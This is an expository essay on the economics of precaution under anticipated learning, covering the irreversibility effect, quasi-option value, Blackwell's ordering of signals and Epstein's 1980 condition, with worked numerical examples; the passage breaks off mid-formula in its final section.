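# When Expecting to Learn More Justifies Less Precaution Now

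## What does it mean to say that expected learning changes precaution?

The economics of precaution studies decisions about activities that may be harmful, made before anyone knows how harmful they are. Burning fossil fuels is the usual example; asbestos, contaminated blood products and infected cattle feed are others. People making these decisions can normally expect to know more before they decide again, because research continues. Economists call this prospect anticipated learning, and since the 1970s they have asked how it should affect the decision made today. They first concluded that it calls for more caution when a project can't be undone. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein gave a general condition under which it can call for less. Precaution here means choosing less exposure to a risk in the first period than one otherwise would.

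The question also arises in law. Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) states that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This is the best-known version of the precautionary principle. Economists sometimes cite it as Article 15, and Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, quote it with "and" in place of "or", which would leave out serious but reversible damage.

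Gollier and colleagues found the precautionary principle "devoid of practical content" as it stood. They restated it as a claim that economic theory can confirm or refute, that a society expecting better information should make no less effort at prevention now than an otherwise identical society expecting none. This goes beyond the Rio text, which doesn't mention future research. But the reading seems fair, because postponing a measure makes sense only if the delay brings some benefit, and the usual candidate is information.

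"Learn then act" means delaying costly measures until research has shown how severe the danger is, then fitting the measures to it. "Act then learn" means restricting the activity now and revising the restriction later. According to Webster (2000), in *The Curious Role of “Learning” in Climate Policy*, the most common argument in the climate debate was that we should do less now because we will know more later, which is a form of "learn then act". The response to ozone depletion shows how this can look in practice. As Treich (2000) recounts in *Décision séquentielle et Principe de Précaution*, scientists knew by 1974 that chlorine could destroy ozone at high altitude, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol thirteen years later. Treich grants that in 1974 the costs of cutting emissions would probably have exceeded the expected benefits, but objects that this calculation ignores both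 the irreversibility of the damage and the growth of knowledge. The same choice arises for artificial intelligence because AI systems improve faster than evidence about their risks accumulates. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that requiring too high a standard of evidence for regulation can lead to the systematic neglect of certain risks.

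### The two-period problem

The question can be posed with two periods. In the first, society (or whoever decides for it) chooses *a*, the amount of the risky activity, where a higher *a* means more exposure. Then a signal *y* arrives, such as a study, a test result, or an expert's report. Society uses it to revise its beliefs about *x*, the unknown state of the world that determines how harmful the activity is, and then makes its second choice, *b*. Finally, *x* becomes known and any harm occurs. The signal can therefore inform *b* but not *a*, and it arrives whatever *a* was. Webster calls this autonomous learning, to distinguish it from learning that society has to buy or that it gains by watching how the climate and the economy evolve.

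Before the signal, society's beliefs are a probability p(x) for each state, the prior. Afterwards they are the posterior, p(x | y), which follows from Bayes' rule:

p(x | y) = p(x) · p(y | x) / p(y)

A signal raises belief in a state if the signal is more likely in that state than it is overall. Treich illustrates this rule with someone who listens to a weather bulletin before deciding whether to take an umbrella. A more reliable bulletin changes the listener's beliefs more.

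Now let u(a) be the benefit of the activity in the first period and w(a, b, x) the welfare of the second period, harm included. The first choice may also limit the second, so write B(a) for the values of *b* that remain possible after *a*. If no signal is coming, society picks *a* to maximise

u(a) + max over b of E[ w(a, b, x) ]

where E is the average over the prior and *b* ranges over B(a). If a signal is coming, society maximises

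u(a) + the average over y of { max over b of E[ w(a, b, x) | y ] }

The signal changes only where the maximum over *b* is taken. Without a signal, society must choose the same *b* for every state, but with one it can choose *b* according to the signal. J(a, p) is the most that society can expect from the second period if it enters that period with first choice *a* and beliefs *p*. Society therefore chooses *a* to maximise u(a) + J(a, prior) without a signal, and u(a) plus the average of J(a, posterior) with one.

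In Gollier and colleagues' model, *a* and *b* (c₁ and c₂ in the paper) are the amounts of a possibly toxic product that society consumes in the first and second periods. Second-period welfare is v(b − x(δa + b)), where v is an increasing, concave utility function and δ is the share of the first period's consumption that is still toxic in the second. In their numerical example, δ is 0.9 and *x* is either 0.8 or 1.15, with equal odds. A unit consumed in the second period therefore brings a net gain of 0.2 if the product is mild and a net loss of 0.15 if it is dangerous.

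### The same risk in two worlds

Expected learning changes precaution if the best *a* is different in two worlds that differ only in how much society will know before it chooses *b*. The prior, the benefits and the possible harms are the same in both. As Gollier and colleagues put it, "The risk is the same in each economy; only the experts differ". Expected learning favours precaution if the best *a* is lower in the world with the better experts, and more risk now if it is higher. Both choices of *a* are made before any signal arrives, and comparing them does not settle how strict either should be. A grave enough danger could justify severe limits in both worlds, with slightly looser ones where society will learn more.

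An investment example from Treich illustrates the comparison. An irreversible project, such as a dam, costs 500 and yields 200 in the first period. From then on it is worth either 1,000 or nothing, with equal odds. The discount rate is 10%. Building at once has an expected value of −500 + 200 + 500/1.1, or about 155. If society will learn nothing more before the second period, it should build now, because waiting would only let it pay 500 later for an expected 500. If it will learn the project's worth before the second period, it can wait and build only in the good case. Waiting is then worth half of 500, discounted, or about 227. The prospect of learning changes the best first choice from building to waiting, even though the risk is the same.

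Information can be valuable without changing the best *a*. In Treich's example it is valuable and also changes *a*, but Webster showed that if the first choice does not alter the marginal costs of the second, the best *a* is the same with and without learning. This holds even if the information saves society a great deal of money in the second period. Webster also found that several well-known climate studies had addressed related questions, such as what perfect information would be worth at various dates, or how a choice under certainty differs from one under uncertainty that later resolves. Neither of these answers isolates the effect of learning on today's decision.

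### What makes one signal more informative than another

In the toxic product example, let *x* = 1.15 be the dangerous state, with a prior probability of 50%. A weak test raises an alarm in 60% of dangerous cases and 40% of mild ones. By Bayes' rule, an alarm raises the probability of danger to 60%, and no alarm lowers it to 40%. A strong test raises an alarm in 90% of dangerous cases and 10% of mild ones, so the probability moves to 90% or 10%. With either test, the two results are equally likely, so the posteriors average 50%, the same as the prior.

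| | Belief in danger after an alarm | Belief in danger after no alarm | Expected damage per unit after an alarm | Expected damage per unit after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 50% | 50% | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| Weak test | 60% | 40% | 1.01 | 0.94 |
| Strong test | 90% | 10% | 1.115 | 0.835 |

Even the weak test matters for *b*, since after an alarm the expected damage from one more unit exceeds the unit itself.

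The general definition comes from statistics. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) called one experiment more informative than another if, in any decision problem, it lets a statistician attain every pattern of expected losses attainable with the other. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives two equivalent criteria that are easier to picture. The first is garbling, which means that adding noise to the better signal can reproduce the worse one. Here, a clerk who sees the strong test's result and reports the opposite three times in eight reproduces the weak test exactly. The second is that the better signal spreads posterior beliefs more widely around the same prior, so the average of any convex function of the posterior is at least as high. For example, the square of the belief in danger averages 0.25 with no test, 0.26 with the weak test and 0.41 with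 the strong one.

Many pairs of signals cannot be ranked in this sense. For example, suppose a test never gives a false alarm but misses 60% of dangers. It raises the alarm one time in five, making danger certain; otherwise the believed probability of danger falls only to 37.5%. Someone who would act only on near-certain proof of danger prefers this test to the 90/10 one, while someone who would act at even odds prefers the 90/10 one. Blackwell's ordering does not rank such pairs, so theorems that rest on it do not apply to them. Gollier and colleagues avoid this problem in their simulations by using signals that differ only in how far two equally likely messages move a belief from one half.

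### More risk, more information, and news

Better information and greater risk are different, though they are easy to confuse. If the possible damage changes from 0.8 or 1.15 to 0.7 or 1.25, the risk grows because the outcomes are further apart, even though their average is still 0.975. Nobody will learn anything more as a result. If society gets a better test instead, today's risk stays the same, but people's later beliefs about the damage will vary more depending on the test result.

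In some problems the difference disappears. Baker (2006), in *Increasing Risk and Increasing Informativeness*, showed that a single model can answer both questions if the payoff is separable in the random variable. The simplest case is damage proportional to *x*. Suppose a pollutant does either $0 or $40 of damage per ton, with equal probability, and a signal will move the probability of $40 to 25% or 75%. The expected damage is then $10 or $30 per ton, and a society that cares only about the average will act as if those had been the two possible damages all along and the signal perfect. This shortcut generally fails with a curved utility function such as v.

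Receiving news is different from expecting it. Once the strong test comes back positive, society puts the probability of danger at 90% and has an ordinary reason to cut back. Before the test it has no such reason, because the average of its possible posterior beliefs equals its prior. If society expects next year's studies, on average, to make it more worried, it should already be more worried. This is why asbestos is a weaker argument about anticipated learning than it looks. People remember it because the news turned out to be bad, but the effect of expecting news has to be calculated across the good results as well. Treich defines prevention as managing a risk and precaution as managing the wait for information.

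### Two kinds of irreversibility

The word "irreversible" is also ambiguous. Physical irreversibility means that an act cannot be undone, as when a species has gone extinct or a gas has been released into the air. Gollier and colleagues model this by requiring *b* to be at least zero, since society cannot consume a negative amount of the product. This constraint can bind after an alarm from the weak test above, when expected damage is 1.01 per unit and a risk-averse society would like to take back part of what it had consumed.

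Prevention can also be economically irreversible. A power company that installs scrubbers to clean its exhaust gases cannot recover the money if the pollutant proves harmless. The economist Charles Sims adds political inflexibility as another source of irreversibility. Low exposure today can then commit society to low exposure later, whereas physical irreversibility means that high exposure today rules out low exposure later. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, compared the two kinds. A society that is still learning may want to emit less, in case the damage is lasting, or to invest less in pollution control, in case the capital is wasted. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, describes both the sunk costs and the "sunk benefit" of acting early. Irreversibility can therefore favour more or less precaution, depending on what cannot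 be reversed.

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) works through a case that includes both kinds. For a sunk cost of $2 billion, society can end emissions of 300,000 tons a year of a pollutant that decays at 2% a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, but after ten years that figure will change permanently to $10 or $30, with equal odds. At a discount rate of 4%, the policy's benefits are worth $2.5 billion, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. If society could not observe the new figure, waiting ten years would be worth about $165 million less than adopting the policy now. If society can observe it, it will adopt the policy only when the figure is $30, which makes waiting worth $87 million more than adopting now, so expected learning changes the decision towards less precaution.

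Pindyck then halves the decay rate to 1%, which makes the damage more lasting, and acting at once is better than waiting by $0.162 billion. Without the prospect of news, waiting would cost about $0.33 billion, so learning still favours delay, but not enough to outweigh the extra pollution. It favours delay because a society that has already spent its $2 billion cannot use the news. If that society could recover part of the money by dropping the policy in year ten, a case Pindyck considers later, it too might gain from finding out.

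## Why can the prospect of learning push towards caution or away from it?

In Pindyck's example the irreversible step was the policy against pollution. The economists who first worked on learning and irreversibility studied the reverse case, in which the damage is permanent but holding back can be reversed. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the development of wild land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Both papers concluded that a planner who expects to learn more has a stronger reason to leave the land alone for now. This became known as the irreversibility effect, the claim that expecting to learn more favours first choices that keep more options open.

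### The land example

Suppose that developing a piece of land brings a gain of 2 in the first period and, with equal chance, either a gain of 4 or a loss of 5 in the second. Land left wild brings nothing, but society can still develop it in the second period. Society would then get only the gain of 4 or the loss of 5, without the initial 2.

Developing now is worth 2 + ½·4 − ½·5 = 1.5. If society will learn nothing more, waiting is worth 0, because late development would lose 0.5 on average and society would never choose it, so it should develop now. If society will find out in time whether the land is worth 4 or −5, it can wait and develop only in the good case. Waiting is then worth ½·4 = 2, more than the 1.5 from developing now. The information doesn't help a society that has already developed, because it loses the 5 in the bad case either way.

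Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give a short general proof. Let *a* be 1 if society develops now and 0 if it waits. Write D for second-period welfare on developed land and N for second-period welfare on wild land, both of which depend on the unknown state *x*. The choices are then worth:

- develop now: u(1) + E[D]
- wait, with no signal coming: u(0) + max( E[N], E[D] )
- wait, with a signal coming: u(0) + the average over y of max( E[N | y], E[D | y] )

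Developing now has the same value with or without a signal. Waiting is worth at least as much with a signal as without one, because an informed society could ignore the signal and do whatever looked best beforehand. The prospect of learning can therefore strengthen the case for waiting but never weaken it. This result holds even if society is not risk-averse.

Society may still do better not to wait. Suppose the news comes from a survey that is right 80% of the time. A favourable result makes development worth 0.8·4 − 0.2·5 = 2.2, and an unfavourable one rules it out. The two results are equally likely, so waiting is worth 1.1, which is less than developing at once. The survey would have to be right about 89% of the time for waiting to be as good. If it were right less than about 56% of the time, even a favourable result would not justify development, and the survey would be worth nothing.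 Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, makes the general point that learning strengthens the case for holding back only if some possible results would lead society to go ahead and others would not.

### What the result assumes

Arrow, Fisher and Henry assumed either an all-or-nothing choice or benefits proportional to the area developed. The second assumption also leads to an all-or-nothing choice, because if every acre brings the same gain and carries the same risk, society should develop all of them or none.

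They also assumed that the information arrives regardless of what society does in the first period. Fisher and Hanemann think this fits most conservation problems, because people learn what a wild species is worth by researching it, not by clearing its habitat. The result does not apply to offshore oil, because only drilling can show whether a field holds oil in commercial quantities.

A less visible assumption caused most of the later trouble. Second-period welfare is assumed to depend only on *x* and on *b*, the total area developed by the end of the second period. The first choice matters only because *b* cannot be smaller than *a*. Economists call such benefits separable, meaning that today's choice limits what society can do later but does not change what any later choice is worth. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, stress that the classical result holds because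 of this property.

With separable benefits, the result also covers partial development, provided that each further acre adds less benefit than the one before. Keeping one more acre wild lets society avoid a loss on it if the news is bad and still develop it if the news is good. The more informative the news is likely to be, the more that undeveloped acre is worth.

### Quasi-option value

Arrow and Fisher called the extra worth of preservation quasi-option value. The "quasi" distinguishes it from the option value that Burton Weisbrod introduced in 1964, which later research traced to risk aversion. Quasi-option value arises even for a society that cares only about average outcomes, like the one in the land example.

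Arrow and Fisher introduced it to correct a common mistake in cost-benefit analysis, which is to replace uncertain quantities with their expected values. An analyst who did this with the land would compare 1.5 with 0 and recommend development, even if perfect information were about to arrive. A notional tax of 2 on development would correct the mistake by reducing the value of development to −0.5, against 0 for waiting. The full calculation gives the same gap of 0.5.

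The economist A. Myrick Freeman argued in 1984 that quasi-option value need not be positive. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, replied that he had confused this value with the net benefit of preservation. If the land's immediate return were 3 instead of 2, developing now would be worth 2.5 and waiting 2. The net benefit of waiting would be −0.5, but quasi-option value would still be 2. In Arrow and Fisher's account, irreversibility lowers a project's benefits, which the planner then weighs against the costs as usual, so irreversibility alone does not rule a project out.

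Freeman was also right, as Fisher and Hanemann conceded, that quasi-option value is not a separate benefit that one can measure and add to a cost-benefit analysis. An analyst who has modelled the chance to learn has already counted it, so adding it would count it twice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* adds that delay gains nothing if further information cannot resolve the ignorance.

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, clarified that quasi-option value is the value of information given that the first choice is not to develop. People easily confuse this with the value of information in the decision as a whole, which is the difference between the best plan with news and the best plan without it. In the land example, those plans are worth 2 and 1.5, so the news adds 0.5 overall. Quasi-option value is 2, because it compares waiting with news to waiting without it.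 If the immediate return were 3, society would develop in either case and the news would add nothing overall, but quasi-option value would still be 2. With no immediate return, society would wait in either case, and both values would be 2. Fisher and Hanemann show that for all-or-nothing choices, quasi-option value is never less than the overall value of information.

Hanemann also noted that some of these conclusions change once society can develop any share of the land. The right tax on another acre then depends on how much developing that acre reduces the value of information. Graham-Tomasi therefore defines quasi-option value as the tax rather than as a value of information.

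Quasi-option value can be substantial even where preservation looks unpromising. Fisher and Hanemann worked out a partly hypothetical case about a wild relative of corn, found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, that might allow breeders to produce a perennial crop. They assumed a 25% chance that preservation would yield any benefit, up to a maximum of $6.82 billion, and a 90% chance that development would, up to a maximum of $7 billion. Expected future benefits were $0.763 billion from preservation and $3.111 billion from development, yet quasi-option value still came to $0.328 billion. Development was right only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than $0.328 billion.

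### The remedy example

Now suppose a danger has a 50% chance of causing a loss of 20. An early remedy costs 5, a late one costs 8, and either prevents the whole loss. If society will learn nothing more, it can pay 5 now, pay 8 later, or do nothing and lose 10 on average, so it should act now. If it will learn in time whether the danger is real, it can wait and pay the 8 only if it is, which costs 4 on average. It should then wait, which means taking less precaution now.

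The structure is the same as in the land example, except that the irreversible step is now the precaution, as it was in Pindyck's.

But "learn then act" relies on an effective late remedy. If the remedy prevented only half of the loss, a society that waited for news would pay 8 and still lose 10 whenever the danger was real, an average of 9. Without news, it would do nothing and lose 10 on average. News would still make waiting more attractive, by 1, but acting now at a cost of 5 would be far better in either case.

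The prospect of learning can instead justify more precaution when society can use what it learns only if it has already acted. Suppose that no late remedy exists, that an early remedy costs 11, and that society can recover 6 of that by dropping it if the danger turns out not to be real. Without learning, acting costs 11 and doing nothing costs 10 on average, so society should do nothing. With learning, acting costs 11 in the bad case and 5 in the good one, or 8 on average, so society should act.

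Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, found a similar pattern when he compared reversible and irreversible environmental investments. The best initial investment is lower if society might be unable to reduce it later, and higher if society might be unable to increase it. If society might be unable to do either, the best initial investment can be higher or lower than it would be if the investment were reversible.

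### Where information is worth more

In all three cases, the prospect of learning adds the value of the information, given each first choice, to the value of that choice. It therefore favours the choice that makes the information worth more.

| Case | First choice | Value without learning | Value with learning | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Develop now | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Land | Wait | 0 | 2 | 2 |
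| Remedy, late one available | Act now | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Remedy, late one available | Wait | −8 | −4 | 4 |
| Remedy, partly refundable, no late one | Act now | −11 | −8 | 3 |
| Remedy, partly refundable, no late one | Do nothing | −10 | −10 | 0 |

The difference in the last column gives the size of the shift. With the land, waiting goes from 1.5 behind to 0.5 ahead, a shift of 2. In the original remedy example, it goes from 3 behind to 1 ahead, a shift of 4. Whether the prospect of learning reverses the decision depends on how far apart the choices were without it.

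The rule also explains Webster's finding that valuable information can leave today's decision unchanged, which happens when the information is worth the same after either first choice. For choices of any size, the question is how the value of information varies with *a*. De Lara and Gilotte (2010) take this approach in *Precautionary effect and variations of the value of information*, and Epstein's 1980 condition gives a formal test.

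### When the classical result fails

Keeping options open usually makes information more valuable, but not always. Freixas and Laffont (1984), in *On the Irreversibility Effect*, examined choices of any size while keeping benefits separable. According to Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Freixas and Laffont proved that the irreversibility effect holds if total value is strictly quasi-concave in the first choice, which means roughly that value rises to a single peak and then falls. Freixas and Laffont also gave an example of what can happen when this condition isn't met.

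In this example, the first choice sets a ceiling on *b*, so a higher ceiling keeps more options open. The ceiling is free up to 2.5π (about 7.85) and costs 1.25 per unit beyond that. The payoff from *b* is equally likely to be 2b or 1 − cos b. The cosine payoff reaches 2 at π, falls to 0 at 2π and returns to 2 at 3π. An uninformed society always raises *b* to the ceiling, because the expected gain from 2b exceeds any expected loss from the cosine payoff. With a ceiling of 2π, it gets nothing in the cosine state, where an informed society would stop at π and get 2, so information is worth 1 on average. With a ceiling of 3π, the uninformed society also gets 2 in the cosine state, so information is worth nothing. The best ceiling is about 8.90 without learning and 7.85 with it, so learning leads society to keep fewer options open.

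Narain and colleagues object that economists seldom have reason to assume payoffs like these, and that strict quasi-concavity is sufficient for the effect but not necessary. Both objections seem right. The example has little economic relevance, but it shows that more options can substitute for information.

A more ordinary failure occurs when the first choice directly affects later welfare, the case that Epstein took up. Suppose, using the numbers from the remedy example, that a new product brings a benefit of 5 now but leaves its users with a 50% chance of losing 20 later, which a treatment costing 8 would prevent. Without learning, society would treat every user, so using the product is worth 5 − 8 = −3 and society should abstain. With learning, only the half of cases that need treatment incur the 8, so using the product is worth 5 − 4 = 1 and society should use it. The prospect of learning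 is therefore a reason to accept the exposure, even though nobody can undo it. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning does not carry over because benefits are no longer separable. The treatment helps only people who have used the product, so the information is worth 4 to a society that takes the risk and nothing to one that abstains.

Salanié and Treich's intuition for such cases is that a society that expects to be well informed will make fewer mistakes in the second period, so it has less reason to avoid a first choice that makes those mistakes more harmful. They note that this conflicts with the usual idea of flexibility, since such a choice looks less flexible.

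They also show how much the classical result depends on treating irreversibility as an absolute limit. In one version of the forest problem, they replace the rules that society cannot replant or cut more than the whole forest with costs that rise smoothly as it approaches those limits. Today's cutting then affects the cost of later decisions. If the costs are quadratic, learning has no effect on how much society should cut today, even though society will use what it learns to decide how much to cut tomorrow. Learning favours less cutting today, as in Arrow and Fisher's result, if the cost curves bend more sharply near the limits, and more cutting if they bend less sharply there.

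Narain and colleagues defend the irreversibility effect by redefining flexibility. When a firm has to fix its capital before it learns the price of what it makes, they call a capital stock more flexible if it allows a wider range of output, which sometimes means less capital and sometimes more. Under this definition, the effect holds in a case where Epstein had found a violation. The definition is reasonable for a firm, but it makes the effect less useful as an argument for precaution. In the product example, someone could call using the product the flexible choice because it leaves a worthwhile decision about treatment for later. The irreversibility effect would then hold, but it would favour exposure.

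## What condition settles the direction in general?

When society has only two initial options, the prospect of learning favours the one that makes the information more valuable. But many decisions are about quantity, such as how much land to clear or how many people to expose to a new product. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) gives a condition that covers these decisions. It concerns J_a, the derivative with respect to *a* of the best expected second-period welfare, J(a, p). J_a measures how a little more exposure today changes the best welfare society can expect later.

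### Two examples with partial choices

Suppose that society can develop any share *a* of the land in the earlier example, and that the immediate gain per unit falls evenly from 4 on the best land to 0 on the worst. Developing all of it still brings 2 in the first period. In the second period, developed land brings 4 in the good state and −5 in the bad one, as before. If *p* is the probability of the bad state, this averages 4 − 9p per unit. When that is positive, society will develop the rest of the land anyway, so a slightly larger *a* makes no difference to the second period. When it is negative, society will stop, and any extra land it has already developed costs it 9p − 4 per unit. Therefore

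J_a = min( 0, 4 − 9p )

As *p* rises, this line is flat and then turns downward, so it is concave.

In the product example, let *a* be the share of people who use the product, and let the immediate benefit per user fall evenly from 10 to 0, which again gives the earlier total of 5. Each user faces a probability *p* of losing 20, and a treatment costing 8 prevents the loss. One more user therefore costs society 20p or 8, whichever is less:

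J_a = −min( 20p, 8 )

This line falls until *p* reaches 40% and is flat from there on, so it is convex.

In both examples, society should raise *a* until the immediate gain from a little more exposure equals its average later cost. With a prior of 50%, the best choices are:

| What society will learn | Later cost per unit of land | Best share of land to develop | Later cost per user | Best share of users |
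|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 87.5% | 8 | 20% |
| The result of a test that is right 80% of the time | 1.6 | 60% | 6 | 40% |
| The true state | 2.5 | 37.5% | 4 | 60% |

Perfect information cuts development by more than half and triples the use of the product.

### The theorem and its proof

Epstein's theorem compares the best first choices under two signals, one more informative than the other in Blackwell's sense:

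- If J_a is concave in *p*, the more informative signal lowers the best *a* or leaves it unchanged.
- If J_a is convex in *p*, the more informative signal raises the best *a* or leaves it unchanged.
- If J_a is neither, the direction depends on the case.

The proof takes only a few lines. Call the more informative signal Y and the less informative one Y′, and let a* be the best first choice when society expects Y. At a*, a little more exposure brings neither gain nor loss:

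u′(a*) + the average of J_a(a*, posterior) under Y = 0

Now keep *a* at a* and replace Y with Y′. Since Y spreads the posteriors more widely, a concave J_a has an average at least as high under Y′, and so

u′(a*) + the average of J_a(a*, posterior) under Y′ ≥ 0

A society that expects only Y′ would thus gain, or at least not lose, from a small step above a*. Its total welfare is concave in *a* with a single peak, so the peak lies at a* or higher. The better-informed society therefore chooses no more exposure than the less-informed one. If J_a is convex, both the inequality and the conclusion are reversed.

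The proof requires total welfare to be concave and differentiable in *a*, with a unique best choice. It restricts the curvature of J_a only at a*. Epstein includes the first-period benefit in J, but this makes no difference here because u′(a) does not vary with beliefs.

A better signal changes the choice only if J_a bends somewhere between the posteriors that the signal can produce. In the product example, a test that moves the probability of danger from 50% to 60% or 40% leaves the best share of users at 20%, because after either result treatment costs no more than going without it. Epstein made the same point about a planner who can pave farmland for highways. If two messages would both lead the planner to stop paving, being unable to tell them apart doesn't change how much to pave now.

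The theorem also extends beyond two periods. In Graham-Tomasi's many-period version, a planner extracts a resource over time, and the derivative of the value function with respect to the remaining stock is the shadow price, or the value of one more unit. If this price is convex in beliefs, better information leads the planner to extract less now. Convexity of J_a has the opposite effect because J_a is the derivative with respect to the amount already used.

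### Why J is convex but J_a need not be

For any fixed *b*, expected welfare is the probability-weighted average of welfare across states, so it is a straight line in *p*. J is the highest of these lines at each *p*, so it can bend upward but never downward. J is therefore convex in every model of this kind, which is why free information can never make society worse off.

But J_a measures the difference between J at two slightly different levels of *a*. J is convex at each level, and subtracting one convex function from another can give almost any shape. There is also an economic reason, which is that society chooses *b* to maximize its welfare, not to minimize the welfare lost from extra exposure. When news changes *b*, that loss may rise or fall.

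A small change to the product example makes J_a neither concave nor convex. Suppose people who abstain at first can start using the product in the second period, when it would bring them a benefit of 4. They face the same danger and can buy the same treatment, so they will start only if the probability of danger is below 20%. J_a is then flat at −4 up to 20%, falls to −8 at 40%, and is flat after that, so it bends downward at 20% and upward at 40%.

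Suppose a product has a 30% chance of being dangerous before any testing, and compare two possible tests. A clearing test proves five in fourteen safe products safe and never clears a dangerous one, so the probability of danger falls to 0 if the product is cleared and rises to 40% if it isn't. A detecting test catches five in twelve dangerous products and never gives a false alarm, so the probability rises to 100% if the test detects danger and falls to 20% if it doesn't.

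| What society will learn | Worth of the news to a user | Worth of the news to someone who abstains | Best share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| The clearing test's result | 0 | 1 | 30% |
| The detecting test's result | 1.5 | 0 | 55% |
| The true state | 3.6 | 2.8 | 48% |

The clearing test helps only those who waited, because no result makes treatment strictly better than going without it. The detecting test helps only those who already use the product, because no result makes late use strictly worthwhile. Perfect information is better than either test, but replacing the clearing test with it raises the best share of users, while replacing the detecting test with it lowers that share. This is what Epstein meant by an ambiguous direction. If J_a is neither concave nor convex, there is a signal for which one less informative signal gives a higher best *a* and another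 gives a lower one. The 1997 global warming model by the economists Alistair Ulph and David Ulph satisfies neither of Epstein's conditions.

### The same condition as a value of information

Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, related the worth of flexibility to the amount of information that a person expects to receive. Their approach leads to an equivalent reading of the theorem: better information lowers the best *a* if the value of that information, given the first choice, falls as *a* rises. De Lara (2009), in *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"*, sets out the argument. Let V(a) be the amount by which expected welfare is higher with Y than with Y′ when the first choice is *a*. Then

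total welfare with Y = total welfare with Y′ + V(a)

Suppose that a′ is the best choice with Y′ and that V falls as *a* rises. Raising *a* above a′ then lowers both terms on the right, so a society that expects Y never wants to exceed a′. This proof does not require welfare to be concave or differentiable.

The two conditions are equivalent. The slope of V in *a* equals the average of J_a under Y minus its average under Y′. If J_a is concave in *p*, the wider spread of posteriors under Y makes this difference zero or negative, so V never rises with *a*. Conversely, suppose that V never rises with *a*, whatever the prior and the signals, and let Y′ carry no information. Then the average of J_a over the posteriors under Y is never higher than J_a at the prior, which means J_a is concave. In the land example, perfect information is worth 2 − 2a, which falls as development increases, while in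 the original product example it is worth 4a, which rises with *a*.

Knowing V for the two signals being compared is enough to settle the direction, even if V would behave differently for other signals. De Lara and Gilotte use this for signals that Blackwell's ordering does not rank, and illustrate the method with DICE, William Nordhaus's model of climate and the economy. Their condition also covers endogenous risk, where the first choice affects the danger itself, and active learning, where it affects what society will find out. With offshore oil, for example, information comes only from drilling, so the prospect of learning favours drilling.

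### Flexibility

Jones and Ostroy wanted to explain why people hold money. As Graham-Tomasi presents their definition, one position is more flexible than another if a person can reach more positions from it at any given cost. Someone who expects news about asset returns might therefore keep some wealth in cash until the news arrives.

Salanié and Treich show that a trading cost alone is not enough for this explanation. If the cost depends smoothly on the size of the trade, expecting news does not change the best initial portfolio. The investor can make the same trades at the same cost from any starting portfolio, so the news is worth the same whichever one they hold. In the original model, investors have a reason to hold money because they cannot hold a negative amount of any other asset or more than a fixed amount, and these limits prevent some trades.

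*Making Information More Valuable* (Whitmeyer, 2022) works out which added options make information more valuable. Its example is a doctor who does not know whether a patient's hand is sprained, broken, or broken with the bone displaced. At first the doctor can only do nothing or apply a cast. If surgery becomes available, every possible scan is worth at least as much as before, because surgery replaces only one of the existing treatments, and only at some beliefs. If gentle exercises become available instead, they are the best choice at middling beliefs, where the doctor used to be undecided between a cast and nothing. A scan that changes those beliefs only a little then loses the value it had, because the doctor would prescribe exercises whatever the result.

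Whitmeyer proves that adding a single option makes all information at least as valuable, whatever the prior, only if the new option is best solely at beliefs where one particular existing option used to be best. He also shows that removing options cannot make all information more valuable if at least one useful option remains and removing the others makes a difference. Arrow and Fisher's kind of irreversibility removes options, so it cannot raise the value of every signal, but it can raise the value of some, as the ceiling in Freixas and Laffont's example did.

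### Tracing the condition to a model's ingredients

The theorem is hard to apply mainly because J already contains the solution to the second-period problem. Economists specify benefits and damages rather than J, and J_a can be convex in one model and concave in another that looks similar.

In an example from Salanié and Treich, a firm first decides how well to protect its capital against an accident, then learns something about the probability *x* of the accident, and then decides how much capital *b* to hold. Salanié and Treich use *a* for protection, but here *a* is the share of the risk that remains, so that a higher *a* still means more exposure. Second-period welfare is then v(b) − abx, where v(b) is the profit from the capital.

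Let x̄ be the expected probability of an accident after the news. The firm chooses *b* so that v′(b) = ax̄, and J_a = −bx̄. A little more exposure thus costs the firm x̄ on each unit of capital that it will hold. Bad news raises x̄ but also leads the firm to hold less capital, so the cost can rise or fall. Suppose that the probability of an accident is equally likely to be 10% or 40%, and let *a* be 1:

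| Profit v(b) | Best capital | Cost of exposure without news | Average cost with perfect news | Effect of learning on exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2√b | 1/x̄² | 4 | 6.25 | lowers it |
| log b | 1/x̄ | 1 | 1 | none |
| −1/b | 1/√x̄ | 0.5 | 0.474 | raises it |

All three profit functions rise with capital at a decreasing rate, and this shared shape does not show which way learning will work. They differ in how strongly the firm responds to news. With 2√b, the firm expands so much after good news that its expected losses are higher than after bad news, so the prospect of news makes protection more worthwhile. With −1/b, the firm barely adjusts, and its losses are highest after bad news. The direction of the effect depends on whether −v′/v″ grows faster or more slowly than *b*, which involves the third derivative of v, and few economists have evidence about third derivatives.

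Salanié and Treich's general theorem replaces the condition on J with one on second-period welfare w(a, b, x) itself. Using subscripts for derivatives, it asks whether there are functions d(a, b) and M(a, b) such that, in every state *x*,

w_ab + w_bb · d = M · w_b

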